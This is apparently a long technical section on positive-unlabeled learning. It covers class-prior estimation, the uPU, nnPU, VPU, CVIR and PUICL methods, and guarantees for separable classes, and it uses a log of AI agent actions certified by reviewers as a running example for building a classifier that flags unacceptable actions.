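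Garg and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at the square-root rate if some top bin holds a fixed fraction of the positives and no negatives. Such a bin is an anchor set defined by the classifier's scores. The scores needn't be calibrated, as long as enough positives rank above every negative. If the best bin contains negatives, the estimate is too high by up to (1 − κ)qₙ/qₚ. For the altered log, this bound is 0.1 × 0.3/0.667 = 0.045, the same overestimate as before.

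A smaller bin usually contains a lower proportion of negatives, but its estimate has more sampling error. With the two bell curves and a true share of 0.5, a cut-off at 1 uses half the positives, and the estimate approaches 0.523 as the sample grows. A cut-off at 3 uses only 2.3 percent of the positives, and the estimate approaches 0.5007.

Training can also spoil the top bin, because a large neural network eventually memorizes the unlabeled positives as negatives and its scores stop separating the classes. Garg and colleagues' full method, (TED)ⁿ, therefore alternates between estimating the share of positives and training the classifier. In each round of training, it removes that fraction of the unlabeled items, starting with the most positive-looking, and treats the rest as negatives.

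They tested it on image and text datasets in which half of the unlabeled items were positive. DEDPUL, by Ivanov, also works from classifier scores, while TIcE, by Bekker and Davis, uses a decision tree to look for a region that contains only positives. The table shows absolute errors. The results in the first two rows are for ResNet, a standard image network.

| Task | (TED)ⁿ | Best bin | DEDPUL | KM2 | TIcE | Elkan and Noto |
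|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of image, split into two groups | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.192 |
| Dogs and cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.226 |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | – | – | 0.120 |

On its own, best bin estimation was about as accurate as DEDPUL, and its main advantage is that it comes with a proof. For both methods, Garg and colleagues used true labels, which a real user would lack, to decide when to stop training the classifiers. (TED)ⁿ did not need these labels, but its accuracy depends heavily on the network. With a simpler network on the first task, its error was 0.225, compared with 0.138 for DEDPUL.

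Best bin estimation remains in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) relies on it to supply the class prior.

These errors are more serious when negatives are rare. An error of 0.03 is modest if half the items are negative. If 10 percent are negative, an estimate could fall anywhere between 7 and 13 percent, and if 1 percent are, the error is three times the share being estimated. A wrong π then affects both the training of a classifier and the measurement of its errors.

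### Replacing irreducibility with other knowledge

Zhu and colleagues showed how to recover π when no kind of item is certain to be positive. Take any region A where positives occur, and let s be the highest value of p(y = 1 | x) in it. Then

π = s × (the smallest ratio of F to H within A).

Irreducibility is the special case in which A covers all positives and s = 1. In the altered log, 6,000 of the 6,300 routine actions are acceptable, so s = 0.952 and π = 0.952 × 0.945 = 0.9. The borderline group also gives π = 0.811 × 1.11 = 0.9.

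This requires knowing s, which PU data do not provide. Experts can estimate it by checking a random sample from one region and recording both approvals and rejections. In the altered log, checking 100 random routine actions would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one unacceptable action, which would show that the routine group is not an anchor set. Checking 400 would typically determine s to within about 2 percentage points and place π between about 0.88 and 0.92.

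An upper limit on p(y = 1 | x) also helps. If auditors know only that at most 97 percent of routine actions are acceptable, the estimate falls from 0.945 to 0.917. Zhu and colleagues proved that a valid limit never increases the long-run bias. Such limits can come from outside the data. For example, more customers express interest in a product than buy it, so a survey of interest can cap the probability of a purchase.

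The SuMPE algorithm works with any existing estimator. It keeps each unlabeled item with a probability equal to the upper limit for items of that kind, runs the estimator on the items it kept, and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. This reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations of estimator and test problem. With the kernel method on simulated radiation data, for example, the error fell from 0.163 to 0.042. The tests provided suitable extra information in every case, so they show how much it helps when available, but not how easy it is to get.

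An earlier method by Yao and colleagues, called regrouping, doesn't require this knowledge. It copies the most positive-looking tenth of the unlabeled items into the positive sample before estimating. Zhu and colleagues proved that this always lowers the long-run estimate, even when the estimate wasn't too high. The adjustment is cautious, but its size is arbitrary. It would give 0.904 for the altered log, which is close to the truth, but 0.86 for the original log.

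*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) objects that s is usually unavailable and proposes a different assumption: two features, such as time of day and file size, are statistically independent among unacceptable actions. Like the kernel method, this approach subtracts a trial share of the positive distribution from the population. At the true share, the remainder is the distribution of the negatives, so the two features are independent in it, whereas at other shares they are generally dependent.

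To test this, Hirose and colleagues moved 20 percent of the positives into the negative class, which breaks irreducibility. Their method's average errors on four datasets ranged from 0.013 to 0.053, compared with 0.027 to 0.152 for the kernel method. They also shuffled the features so that independence held exactly, which favors their method. On unshuffled breast cancer and dry bean data, the errors were 0.018 to 0.050, but they used labeled negatives to find suitable pairs of features.

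Unlike irreducibility, this assumption has consequences that one can check without labels. Kanamori and colleagues explain that once an estimator has produced a candidate for the hidden distribution, one can use fresh data to check whether the two features are independent in it. Failing the check counts against the assumption, but passing it does not prove the candidate is right. Hirose and colleagues turned this check into a formal test that works with an estimated share. In simulations with two unlabeled mixtures, the test detected a mild dependence 57 percent of the time with 500 items in each sample and 99 percent with 2,000.

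## Training with unbiased and non-negative risk estimators

With an estimate of π, a learner can compute a classifier's risk without verified negatives, and can train a classifier by minimizing that risk. Let p(x), p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the distributions of features in the population, among positives and among negatives. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

(1 − π)p₋(x) = p(x) − πp₊(x).

An average over the negatives, multiplied by 1 − π, therefore equals an average over the population minus π times an average over the positives. Let Qᵤ(f) be the average loss over the population when every item counts as a negative, and Q₊(f) the average loss over the positives when they count as negatives. Then (1 − π)R₋(f) = Qᵤ(f) − πQ₊(f), and

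R(f) = πR₊(f) − πQ₊(f) + Qᵤ(f).

With the simple loss, Qᵤ is the share of all items that the classifier accepts, and Q₊ is the share of positives that it accepts. Each term has its own job:

- πR₊ charges for rejected positives.
- Qᵤ charges for every accepted item, as if all of them were negative.
- −πQ₊ refunds the part of that charge that fell on positives.

For the log, the formula gives the same risks as the true labels did:

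| Rule | πR₊ | πQ₊ | Qᵤ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept routine actions only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training replaces the exact averages with sample averages. Averages over the labeled positives estimate R₊ and Q₊, assuming SCAR, and an average over the unlabeled items estimates Qᵤ. In one-sample data such as the log, the average for Qᵤ must also include the certified actions. For any fixed classifier, the resulting risk estimate averages to the true risk over repeated samples, so the method is called unbiased PU learning, or uPU.

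### Which losses work

The simple loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives a training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Practitioners replace it with a surrogate ℓ(t, y), the loss from giving a score t to an item of class y, where y is +1 or −1 and a positive score means acceptance. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), studied losses that satisfy a symmetric condition:

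ℓ(t, +1) + ℓ(t, −1) = 1

Then Q₊ = 1 − R₊, and the risk simplifies to 2πR₊ + Qᵤ − π. Minimizing it means separating labeled positives from unlabeled items with suitable weights on the two kinds of error, which standard software can do.

The hinge loss, which ordinary support vector machines use, is not symmetric, so it adds a penalty to the shortened formula for confident scores on positives. This penalty grows with π. When π is large enough, a simple classifier can do best by giving every item a score of 1, which accepts everything. Du Plessis and colleagues observed this when separating handwritten zeros from each of the other nine digits. At π = 0.9, the hinge loss gave error rates of about 9.9 percent on all nine pairs because the classifier accepted practically every negative, and negatives were 10 percent of the data. The ramp loss, a symmetric version that stops rising at 1, gave error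 rates between 1.4 and 8.9 percent.

Symmetric losses have a drawback of their own: none of them is convex. A convex objective has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. The full three-term formula is unbiased for other losses too, but subtracting πQ₊ can destroy convexity. In *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), the same group found losses that avoid this. They satisfy a linear-odd condition:

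ℓ(t, +1) − ℓ(t, −1) = −t

If a convex loss takes values at a score and its negative that differ by a linear function of the score, the labeled positives add only a linear term to the objective, which therefore stays convex. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, as does the "double hinge" loss, which was designed for this purpose. The double hinge loss matched the accuracy of the non-convex method with much less computation. Convexity holds only for models whose scores are linear in their parameters, which excludes deep networks.

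### When unlabeled data beat verified negatives

Niu and colleagues' condition for PU learning to have the lower error limit comes from comparing two bounds. Apart from a common factor, these are:

- π/√n₊ + (1 − π)/√n₋ for training on positives and negatives;
- 2π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ for training on positives and unlabeled items.

The factor of 2 arises because PU learning uses the labeled positives twice, once to estimate the loss on positives and once to estimate the correction subtracted for positives in the unlabeled data. A higher π makes the condition harder to meet because it reduces the weight on the negatives' loss, so fewer verified negatives suffice, and because it magnifies any error in the correction.

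Collecting more unlabeled data helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited supply, the PU bound is lower only if

n₋ < n₊ × ((1 − π)/π)².

With the log's 1,800 certified actions and π = 0.9, that is 22 verified negatives, compared with ten for the actual 10,000 unlabeled actions. The same theory covers training on only negatives and unlabeled items. With 80 or more randomly drawn negatives, the bound for this kind of training would be lower than the one for training on positives and negatives.

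Niu and colleagues also measured actual errors, using 45 positives and five negatives drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, with π = 0.5. By their condition, PU learning should overtake ordinary training at about 45 unlabeled items. With 100 unlabeled items and π varying, it should lose its advantage at about π = 0.58. The measured error curves crossed close to these points, and nine benchmark datasets gave similar results. These tests used only five verified negatives, and the theory assumes that the model isn't too flexible.

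### How a flexible model breaks the estimate

That assumption fails for large neural networks. Suppose that, in the two-sample version of the case, a network accepts 98 percent of the certified actions it was trained on and 86 percent of the unlabeled ones. The estimated share of false acceptances is

0.86 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.86 − 0.882 = −0.022.

A negative share is impossible. If the network accepted 98 percent of all acceptable actions, those accepted actions alone would make up 88.2 percent of the log. The network must be scoring certified actions higher than similar uncertified ones, which it can do by memorizing the training data.

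Training reinforces this behavior because the estimated risk, 0.018 − 0.022 = −0.004, is lower than the zero risk of a perfect classifier. A network that used memorization to accept every certified action and reject the whole log would have an estimated risk of −0.9. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower limit.

If the same figures came from fresh data, the likely fault would instead be a π that is too high for the unlabeled set, because sampling error would be only about 0.005. π can be at most 0.86/0.98 = 0.878, by the ratio argument used to estimate it.

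In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images, and compared it with the same network trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives. The network had about 500 times as many parameters as there were labeled images. The uPU risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On test data, uPU did better than training on positives and negatives at first, but worse by the end.

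### The non-negative estimator

Their remedy, nnPU, stops the estimated loss on negatives from going below zero:

R(f) ≈ πR₊(f) + max{0, Qᵤ(f) − πQ₊(f)}

For the network above, this gives 0.018 instead of −0.004. Training processes the data in small batches. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute r = Qᵤ − πQ₊ from the batch.
2. If r is at least −β, take an ordinary training step that lowers the full uPU risk.
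3. If r is below −β, take a step that raises r, with the step size multiplied by γ.

The corrective step lowers the scores of the labeled positives in the batch and raises those of the unlabeled items, which partly undoes the memorization. The tolerance β allows for noise in small batches. At β = 0 the algorithm corrects every negative risk estimate, and at the largest permitted β it becomes ordinary uPU. The discount γ ranges from 0, which skips the correction, to 1, which applies it in full.

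If a classifier accepts 98 percent of positives and its true r is 0.02, noise would make the estimated r negative in about three out of ten batches of 18 certified and 100 unlabeled actions. With β = 0, each of those batches would push up the scores of unlabeled actions, including unacceptable ones.

Clipping can only raise an estimate, so the nnPU estimate is too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided that the classifier's loss on negatives stays above some positive level. With the simple loss, if a is the share of the population that a fixed classifier falsely accepts, the chance that clipping has any effect is at most

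exp(−2a² / (π²/n₊ + 1/nᵤ)).

For the two-sample case, a classifier that accepts half of the unacceptable actions has a = 0.05, and the chance is at most about 1 in 9,000. For a classifier that accepts a tenth of them, the limit is 70 percent, which guarantees little. So the bias is hardest to rule out for classifiers that make few false acceptances, which are the ones a safety team would want.

The estimate still approaches the true risk as the samples grow, at the best possible rate, π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ. For symmetric losses and a very large unlabeled set, clipping also reduces the mean squared error. The bound on the trained classifier's error has the same order as for uPU, but it is uninformative for a network that can fit any set of labels. The evidence that nnPU works with such networks is therefore mainly experimental.

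### Tests on digits, text and photographs

Kiryo and colleagues compared uPU, nnPU and ordinary training on four datasets, using 1,000 labeled positives and treating the whole training set as unlabeled. They used the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric and has a nonzero slope everywhere, with β = 0 and γ = 1. They calculated the numbers of negatives from their formula.

| Dataset | Positives are | π | Verified negatives in ordinary training |
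|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even digits | 0.49 | 271 |
| epsilon | One of its two classes | 0.50 | 250 |
| 20News | Four groups of newsgroup topics | 0.44 | 405 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vehicles rather than animals | 0.40 | 563 |

Over ten random samplings, uPU overfitted on every dataset, and nnPU corrected this. nnPU also had lower test risk than ordinary training on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and about the same on 20News.

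The comparison with ordinary training favors nnPU by design, because the formula sets the number of negatives at a quarter of the level where the two error bounds would be equal with unlimited unlabeled data. At π = 0.9, the formula would allow only three negatives for every 1,000 positives, and beating a classifier trained with so few negatives would be a much less useful result.

None of these datasets is mostly positive, whereas a log of agent actions usually would be. Later work on imbalance has tended to focus on rare positives instead. For example, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) combines nnPU with a loss that emphasizes hard examples to find rare positives such as misstated financial accounts.

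### Training with the wrong class prior

A user has to supply π, and the estimate may be off. Kiryo and colleagues repeated their tests with π misstated by up to 20 percent of its value in either direction. On MNIST, larger errors gave worse results, and understating π did more harm than overstating it. On the other three datasets, a value above the truth gave the lowest test risk:

| Dataset | Best stated value | Other results |
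|---|---|---|
| epsilon | 1.1π | π and 1.2π were about as good |
| 20News | 1.1π | π was second, 1.2π third |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2π | π and 1.1π were about equal |

They suggest that a higher stated π makes clipping more frequent, which better protects nnPU from the overfitting seen in uPU. That would be a side effect of imperfect training, so it would not be a reason to think that overstating π is safe.

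Du Plessis and colleagues had already worked out what an error does without overfitting. If the user states π̂ when the truth is π, a symmetric loss leads the learner to minimize, apart from a constant,

(2π̂ − π)R₊ + (1 − π)R₋.

The weight on false rejections should be π, but using the estimate π̂ makes it 2π̂ − π, which doubles any error in the estimate. If π̂ is half of π or less, the weight is zero or negative and the method fails completely. The formula also partly explains the asymmetry on MNIST. Understating π by 20 percent raises the cut-off from a 50 percent probability of being positive to 62.5 percent, while overstating it by 20 percent lowers the cut-off only to 41.7 percent.

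They conclude that a rough estimate of π is enough when most items are positive. When the true π is 0.9, an estimate of 0.95 moves the cut-off only from 50 to 47 percent. But this conclusion depends on the two kinds of error being equally serious.

### When false acceptances cost more

Suppose a false acceptance is λ times as bad as a false rejection. The risk to minimize is then πR₊ + λ(1 − π)R₋, and the PU version with a stated π̂ is

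π̂R₊ + λ(Qᵤ − π̂Q₊).

Write ε = π̂ − π for the error. For a symmetric loss, Q₊ = 1 − R₊ and Qᵤ = π(1 − R₊) + (1 − π)R₋. Substituting these and dropping a constant gives

[π + (1 + λ)ε]R₊ + λ(1 − π)R₋.

The weight on false acceptances is right, but the weight on false rejections is off by (1 + λ)ε. So λ also multiplies the effect of an error in π. If the learner has enough data and a flexible enough model, it accepts a kind of item when the odds of being positive exceed

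λπ / [π + (1 + λ)ε].

With ε = 0 the required odds are λ to 1, as they should be. For a true π of 0.9, the table gives the required probability that an action is acceptable.

| λ | π stated as 0.88 | π stated correctly | π stated as 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 100 | Rejects everything | 99.0% | 96.9% |

In tests, most estimation errors in π were larger than 0.02. With λ = 100, overstating π by 0.02 triples the tolerated share of unacceptable actions, from 1 to 3 percent. Raising λ further does not restore the lost caution, because the required odds never exceed π/ε, or 45 to 1 here. Understating π by 0.02 makes the classifier useless, because the learner rejects everything at any λ of 44 or more.

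Clipping can make an overstated π more dangerous. With λ = 5 and a stated π of 0.95, the rule that accepts only routine actions has an estimated false-acceptance share of 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.667 = −0.033, which nnPU raises to zero.

| Weighted risk, λ = 5 | Accept routine actions only | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Unclipped, π stated as 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Clipped, π stated as 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

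Both unclipped estimates are too low, but they rank the rules correctly. With clipping, the rule that accepts all 1,000 unacceptable actions appears better. In the log, this reversal happens once the stated π exceeds 0.94. A team that fears false acceptances should therefore choose π from the low end of its plausible range and check how much the decisions change across that range.

*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cut at zero with a different surrogate, which it describes as robust to moderate errors in π.

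### Letting the classifier update the prior

Tuning π to minimize the estimated risk does not work, because setting π to 1 and classifying every example as positive gives an estimated risk of zero. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that validating on PU data would not expose the mistake, because the same choice minimizes the estimated risk there too.

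Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, update π by a separate rule. They start with a value that is too high, train a classifier, take its average score over the unlabeled data as the new π, and repeat. They proved that with the logarithmic loss, a classifier trained on a stated π̂ gives each item its true probability of being positive times π̂/π, capped just below 1. The cap corrects the estimate. In the log, a stated value of 0.98 would give routine actions a score of 1.09 without the cap. The cap holds that score at about 1, so the average score is 0.927. The next rounds give 0.909 and 0.903, approaching 0.9.

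With unlimited data, the procedure ends at the largest share of positives that fits the data, so it relies on the same assumption as most estimators of π. With finite samples, it can also push every item's score toward 1, as happened when Kato and colleagues started at 0.9 and the true share was 0.2. They therefore restart from a lower value whenever the estimate exceeds a limit, which they set to 0.9 in all their experiments. A user with mostly acceptable items would have to raise that limit.

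### A loss without the class prior

Chen and colleagues' method, variational PU learning (VPU), removes π from the training objective. Let Φ(x) be a candidate for the probability that an item with features x is positive. If Φ is right, weighting the population by Φ should reproduce the distribution of the positives. VPU minimizes

log(average of Φ over unlabeled items) − (average of log Φ over labeled positives).

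Under SCAR, this loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between the true distribution of positives and the one that Φ implies. However, doubling or halving every value of Φ leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine Φ only up to a constant factor. VPU divides every score by the largest one, so the most positive-looking item gets a probability of 1. This requires assuming that an anchor set exists, and that assumption would itself determine π.

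In the original log, VPU would correctly give 1 for routine actions and 0.75 for borderline ones. In the altered log, where 300 unacceptable actions look routine, it would give 1 for routine actions instead of the true 0.95, and 0.85 for borderline ones instead of 0.81. With λ = 5, the cut-off is 0.83, so a user would wrongly accept the borderline group. Chen and colleagues proved that if labels are a random sample and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the examples in some region are positive, the error rate exceeds the best possible by at most ε. In the altered log, ε is 0.048, so the bound would allow almost half as many extra errors as there are unacceptable actions.

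A flexible network can also overfit the VPU loss by scoring labeled items 1 and everything else 0. The method counters this by blending pairs of labeled and unlabeled items and requiring each blend's score to lie between the scores of the two items. On images of clothing with 1,000 labels, this raised accuracy from 87.2 to 91.3 percent. The added term penalizes scores that are too low more than scores that are too high, which helps recover unlabeled positives but also favors acceptance.

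The table compares accuracy on five tasks. In the "estimated π" column, nnPU used the kernel estimator KM2.

| Task (positive class) | π | VPU | nnPU, estimated π | nnPU, true π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout (text blocks) | 0.896 | 93.5% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Clothing images (seven of ten types) | 0.70 | 90.8% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Power grids (unstable) | 0.635 | 89.5% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| Medieval manuscripts (copyist A) | 0.411 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 75.9% |
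| Power grids (stable) | 0.365 | 92.6% | 80.8% | 91.5% |

A poor estimate of π clearly accounts for much of nnPU's loss on the power-grid data, though not on the manuscripts. The page-layout task has the share of positives closest to the log's. Accepting every block in that task would be about 89.6 percent accurate, and nnPU with an estimated π improves on that by less than one percentage point. VPU makes a little over a third fewer errors than accepting every block would. The published accuracies don't show how many of the remaining errors are false acceptances.

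### Classifying in context

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents PUICL, a model that needs no training on the user's data. PUICL is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 1.23 million parameters. It takes a table of labeled positives and unlabeled items and outputs a probability for each unlabeled item in a single pass.

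PUICL learned to do this from artificial datasets. For each one, a randomly generated network produced the features and a hidden score, and a cut-off on that score determined the classes. Liu and colleagues then hid all the labels except some of the positive ones, as in PU data, and trained PUICL to recover the hidden labels. The 100,000 training steps took about 15 hours on two graphics processors.

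PU data required two changes to earlier models of this kind. Those models fill in an unknown label with the average of the known ones. With PU data, this would mark every unlabeled item as positive, so PUICL learns a separate marker for "unlabeled". Earlier models also process each test item independently, but PUICL compares all the items with one another because the make-up of the unlabeled set is also evidence.

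Liu and colleagues tested it on 20 tasks made from real tabular datasets, most with about 200 labeled positives, 400 unlabeled positives and 400 unlabeled negatives. The table shows averages. AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. EMPU fits a statistical model of how the two classes differ, and uLSIF estimates the ratio between the labeled and unlabeled distributions.

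| Method | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUICL | 0.882 | 80.2% | 0.758 |
| (TED)ⁿ | 0.832 | 78.6% | 0.759 |
| EMPU | 0.824 | 73.6% | 0.708 |
| VPU | 0.752 | 69.4% | 0.517 |
| uLSIF | 0.841 | – | – |

VPU rejected every item and ranked items no better than chance on three tasks, which lowered its average. Without those tasks, its AUC would be about 0.80, compared with 0.89 for PUICL. VPU's earlier lead over nnPU therefore does not show that it is reliable on small tables. PUICL ranks items clearly better than (TED)ⁿ but is only slightly more accurate.

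PUICL works without a stated π or an explicit assumption that some region is purely positive, but it relies on the user's data resembling its artificial datasets. Those datasets follow SCAR and have 5 to 20 features and 100 to 300 labeled positives, and 10 to 90 percent of their unlabeled items are positive. An agent's log in which 99 percent of actions are acceptable would fall outside that range, and all 20 test tasks were designed for an even split. Liu and colleagues note that PUICL doesn't output an estimate of π, which limits its use where decisions need calibrated cut-offs.

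## Methods and guarantees for classes that do not overlap

In the log, some acceptable and unacceptable borderline actions had the same recorded features, so no classifier could label them all correctly. Richer features might remove that overlap and make the classes separable. Bekker and Davis call classes separable relative to a family of rules if some rule in the family scores every positive at or above a cut-off and every negative below it. If a learner can assume such a rule exists, it can look for a rule that makes no errors instead of weighing one kind of error against the other, and it doesn't need to know π to do so.

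### Finding reliable negatives

Two-step methods first search the unlabeled pool for items that are almost certainly negative, then train an ordinary classifier to tell those items from the labeled positives. Besides separability, they assume smoothness, meaning that similar items usually belong to the same class. They therefore treat unlabeled items far from every labeled positive as "reliable negatives". Some methods measure distance by comparing word frequencies. Others cluster the items and take the clusters that contain no labeled positives.

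Liu and colleagues, in their 2002 work on sorting documents, found reliable negatives with "spies":

1. Move some of the labeled positives, the spies, into the unlabeled pool.
2. Train a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words in a document as independent clues, to separate the remaining labeled positives from the pool. Count the whole pool as negative.
3. Take as reliable negatives all unlabeled items that score lower than every spy.
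4. Train a new classifier, starting from the labeled positives and the reliable negatives.

Training treats the spies and the positives hidden in the pool the same way, so under SCAR their scores have the same distribution. With k spies, a hidden positive therefore has a 1/(k + 1) chance of scoring below all of them. Of the log's 7,200 acceptable actions without certificates, about 40 would end up among the reliable negatives with 180 spies, and about 650 with ten spies. This is why Bekker and Davis warn that the technique needs plenty of labeled examples.

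The last step uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating each remaining item's class and refitting the classifier. Liu and colleagues noticed that the classifier often became less accurate as its fit to the data improved. They therefore estimate the change in error after each round and keep the last classifier that lowered the estimated error. Some later methods instead add the items that the current classifier rejects to the set of negatives, then train the next classifier. An early mistake can spread this way, so one version stops once the classifier rejects more than 5 percent of the labeled positives.

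### Discarding likely positives during training

Garg and colleagues observe that the older methods for picking out negatives have not worked well with deep networks. Their own method, conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), removes likely positives instead. CVIR is the training half of (TED)ⁿ. Used on its own, it needs a value for κ, the share of positives among the unlabeled items. Before each training pass, it sets aside the fraction κ of the unlabeled items that look most positive. It then treats the remaining unlabeled items as negatives, giving them a weight of 1 − κ and the labeled positives a weight of κ.

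Early in training, a network usually scores hidden positives well above negatives, so CVIR can discard the hidden positives before the network memorizes them. (TED)ⁿ begins with ordinary training to separate labeled from unlabeled items, because early estimates of κ are often close to 1 and CVIR would then discard nearly the whole unlabeled pool.

The table compares accuracy on the image and text tasks that Garg and colleagues also used to test estimates of κ. They gave uPU an advantage by using true labels to decide when to stop training it.

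| Task | CVIR, true κ | (TED)ⁿ, estimated κ | nnPU, true κ | uPU, true κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of image, ResNet | 82.3% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
| Ten kinds of image, simpler network | 66.9% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 73.3% | 75.2% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Film reviews | 87.4% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 85.9% |

CVIR's lead over nnPU is about five percentage points on the first task and between 0.2 and 4 points on the others.

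(TED)ⁿ omits the weights on the grounds that they hardly affect deep networks when the classes are separable. They would matter in the original log, where CVIR would set aside all 4,800 uncertified routine actions and 2,400 of the 3,400 uncertified borderline ones, leaving 1,000 borderline actions as negatives. A flexible classifier would then give a borderline action a probability of 0.706 with the weights, which is correct for the uncertified ones, and 0.25 without them.

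### Acceptable items unlike any labeled one

Two-step methods assume that every positive resembles the labeled ones. Suppose 500 of the log's acceptable actions are database repairs, which reviewers never certify. Because repairs look unlike any certified action, they also look unlike any spy. The spy technique would probably count most of them as reliable negatives, and the final classifier would learn to reject repairs. More certificates from the same reviewers would not correct this. A two-step method for learning a robot's safety constraints from demonstrations has the same problem with safe movements that nobody demonstrated.

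For the spy technique, this is mainly a cautious error. CVIR can turn it into false acceptances because it sets aside a fixed number of items. Given the true share of positives, it keeps 1,000 of the 8,200 uncertified actions as negatives. If the 500 repairs score lowest, they make up half of those 1,000, and the 500 unacceptable actions that look most acceptable are set aside with the positives. The network never trains on these unacceptable actions as negatives and may learn to accept them.

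Underestimating κ would be safer here than using its true value. An estimate based on the certificates would miss the repairs and come out at about 6,700/8,200 instead of 7,200/8,200. CVIR would then keep 1,500 actions as negatives, including all 1,000 unacceptable ones, though it would still count the repairs as negatives.

### Accepting every labeled positive and little else

The spy technique is a substitute for a simpler method that Liu and colleagues could analyze but found hard to compute. Among all classifiers in the family that accept every labeled positive, that method chooses the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled items. This works because the risk for symmetric losses is 2πR₊ + Qᵤ − π. If a classifier rejects almost no positives, R₊ is close to zero. Since π is the same for every classifier, minimizing Qᵤ, the share of all items accepted, then minimizes the error.

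Suppose an agent sets the temperature of vaccine refrigerators, and a setting is acceptable exactly when it lies between 2 and 8 °C. The company knows only that the acceptable settings form an interval. The agent's settings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 °C, and reviewers have verified five of them: 2.3, 3.1, 4.8, 6.0 and 7.5. With many unlabeled settings, the rule picks an interval that extends barely beyond the range from 2.3 to 7.5 °C. The rule then wrongly rejects up to 8 percent of all settings and accepts no unacceptable ones.

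If n verified settings are drawn at random from the acceptable ones, the tightest interval containing them misses a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the acceptable settings on average. It takes 473 verified settings to be 95 percent confident that the interval misses at most 1 percent of the acceptable settings.

Richer families of rules need more data. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The VC dimension of intervals is two, because an interval can accept both of two settings, neither, or either one alone, but cannot accept the outer two of three settings and reject the middle one. The VC dimension is three for rules that split a plane along a straight line and N + 1 for linear rules with N features.

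Liu and colleagues proved a general guarantee for separable classes under SCAR. If the family has VC dimension d, the chosen rule's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the labeled positives and the unlabeled items each number at least

M × (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where M is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice the data. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that in the worst case any method needs about d/ε labeled positives, however many unlabeled items it has, so there is little room for improvement.

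The proof also limits false acceptances, the more dangerous error. The true rule accepts every labeled positive, so it is always a candidate, and the chosen rule accepts no more unlabeled items than the true rule does. The chosen rule must therefore reject at least one unlabeled positive for each unlabeled negative it accepts. Apart from sampling error, this means that false acceptances cannot outnumber false rejections, which are rare when there are enough labeled positives.

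All of this fails if the true rule is not in the family. If the acceptable settings were really 2 to 4 °C and 6 to 8 °C, a learner restricted to intervals would also accept everything from 4 to 6 °C, a fifth of all settings. A single bad certificate can cause similar errors. If a reviewer wrongly approved 9.5 °C, the interval would extend to include it, and the learner would wrongly accept 15 percent of all settings.

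### Learning from positives alone

In the refrigerator case, the tightest interval depends only on the verified settings, so the unlabeled ones are unnecessary. Natarajan asked in 1987 which families of rules can be learned without unlabeled examples. As Lee and colleagues explain, Natarajan required the learner to choose a rule from the family itself and never accept a negative example.

Such a learner can accept an item only if every rule that fits the labels accepts it, because any of those rules might be the true one. For intervals, the region that all these rules accept is the smallest interval containing the labeled items, which is itself in the family. For rules that split a plane along a straight line, the region is the smallest convex polygon containing the labeled items. One side of a line always extends beyond a polygon, so the learner cannot use any rule in this family.

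Later researchers let the learner choose rules from outside the family and make some false acceptances, but straight lines still fail. Imagine 1,000 types of action arranged as points around a circle, so that a straight line can cut off any one of them. Reviewers have certified 100 actions, covering about 95 types. Two situations would produce certificates like these:

- All 1,000 types are acceptable and equally common. A learner that rejects the types it has not seen is wrong about 90 percent of actions.
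- One unseen type is unacceptable and makes up half of all actions. A learner that accepts unseen types is wrong about half of all actions.

A modest unlabeled sample settles the matter, because the common type would make up about half of it.

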